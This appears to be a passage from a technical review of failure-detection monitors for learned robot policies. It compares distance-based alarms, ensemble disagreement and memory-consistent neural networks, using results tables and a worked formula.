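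The distance scores in *SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) are a state's distance to stored successes minus its distance to stored failures. They measure whether a state looks more like a failure than a success, rather than how unfamiliar it is. A state at distance 5 from the successes and 3 from the failures scores 2. A state at distance 50 from both scores 0, the same as a state at distance 1 from both, so a completely strange state may not trigger the alarm.

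*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) stores only error states, so a small distance triggers the alarm. It sets the threshold from the distances between these error states and needs no separate held-out set. Because the alarm measures similarity to known dangers, it misses any danger unlike them.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested similar distances with a stricter measure, the average share of failures detected in time at false-alarm rates between 0% and 40%. An alarm unrelated to failure would score about 20% at most. In their hardest test, all tasks that required a certain skill, such as pushing a button, were missing from the training data:

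| Signal | Familiar skills | New skill | Memory | Time per step on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored vectors | 68.5% | 19.0% | 3,056 MB | 369 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 15.9% | 302 MB | 5.4 ms |
| Nearest cluster centre | 37.8% | 20.7% | 1.6 MB | 0.06 ms |
| Podolinsky and colleagues' trained network | 67.8% | 39.0% | 26.5 MB | 0.9 ms |

On familiar skills, the first two distances detect failures early at least as well as the trained network. On a new skill, all three distances do no better than chance. This makes sense because both successful and failed attempts at it are far from the training data. The trained network also misses most failures on the new skill, but it detects about twice as many as the distances do.

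The table also shows why representatives are attractive for monitoring. Each decision of the robot policy covers 400 milliseconds, and searching all the stored vectors on a CPU takes almost that long. Searching only the cluster centres is thousands of times faster and needs about 2,000 times less memory, but it is much less accurate. It is unclear how many centres would be needed to match the accuracy of the full search.

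### What ensembles add

These robot tests do not include a direct comparison with ensembles. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because running several networks takes too much computation and because random network distillation had done better in earlier work. The closest substitute in *SAFE* is the variance of ten actions sampled from the same policy. Its AUROC was only 0.71 but did not fall on new tasks. Sampling the ten actions made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

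*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows where an ensemble can help. A language model planned tasks for a robot and sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. The robot's value networks occasionally gave these actions high values, so the planner chose them. The networks disagreed about ten times as much on such actions as on familiar ones, which made it easy to set a threshold for each skill. Measuring only the distance between states could miss these actions, because the scene is familiar and only the action is strange.

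In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five networks to predict future harm, such as damage, and use disagreement among the networks to make the policy more cautious during training. They explain that this disagreement measures how much a prediction depends on the particular training samples and starting weights. It can come from missing data or unstable training. It does not show that an action is unsafe, and the networks can also agree on a wrong prediction.

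Most direct comparisons between ensembles and distance come from work on predicting future states. Ensemble disagreement did better than the density of the state vector in driving tests by Seo and colleagues, but distance did better in tests by Qiao and colleagues, which included the predicted next state. There is even less evidence for game-playing policies. In a Breakout test by Mittag and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did better than kernel density.

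### Limiting a network's output near stored states

Stored states can also limit what a network does, instead of only triggering an alarm. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, combine a neural policy with a set of representative states, which they call memories. Each memory includes the action that an expert took there. For a state $s$ at distance $d$ from its nearest memory, the output is

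$$f(s) = e^{-\lambda d}\,a + \big(1-e^{-\lambda d}\big)\,L\,\tanh\big(f_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $a$ is the stored action and $f_\theta$ is an ordinary neural network. The function tanh keeps the network's contribution between −1 and 1. $L$ is the largest action the policy may take (here it is not a Lipschitz constant), and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the influence of the memory fades.

At a memory, the policy takes exactly the stored action. As the distance grows, the network gains influence. For a stored action of 0.6, with $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the possible outputs are:

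| Distance | Weight of the stored action | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.41 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.7% | −0.99 | 1.00 |

This prevents erratic actions close to the expert's data, where a small mistake could otherwise start a series of larger ones. But the limit almost disappears in unfamiliar states, so the policy still needs a monitor. The program already calculates $d$, so it can use the same distance for the alarm.

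Sridhar and colleagues prove that two networks with the same memories can differ by at most $2L(1-e^{-\lambda d_{\max}})$ in any state, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance from any possible state to its nearest memory. They also bound how much less reward the policy earns than the expert over $H$ steps, assuming that some network of this form can reproduce the expert. This bound contains the factor $H^2$. For 100 steps with $L = 1$, it improves on the trivial bound only if $\lambda d_{\max}$ is below about 0.01, so it does not explain the policy's performance in practice.

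They choose the memories with *neural gas*, a clustering method that spreads points according to the density of the data, and replace each point with the nearest recorded state. On ten tasks, including ones with a robot hand, a kitchen robot and a simulated car, adding memories improved all three types of network they tested. With 25 human demonstrations per task, the combined policy did 33% better than the next-best method at turning a pen in the robot hand. Randomly chosen memories did much worse than those chosen with neural gas.

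The best results came from using 10% to 20% of the recorded states as memories. With more memories, performance fell towards that of copying the nearest recorded action. This is probably because, in the formula, the network has no effect on the output at a memory, where $d$ is zero, so it learns nothing from that state. If every recorded state is a memory, the network receives no training.
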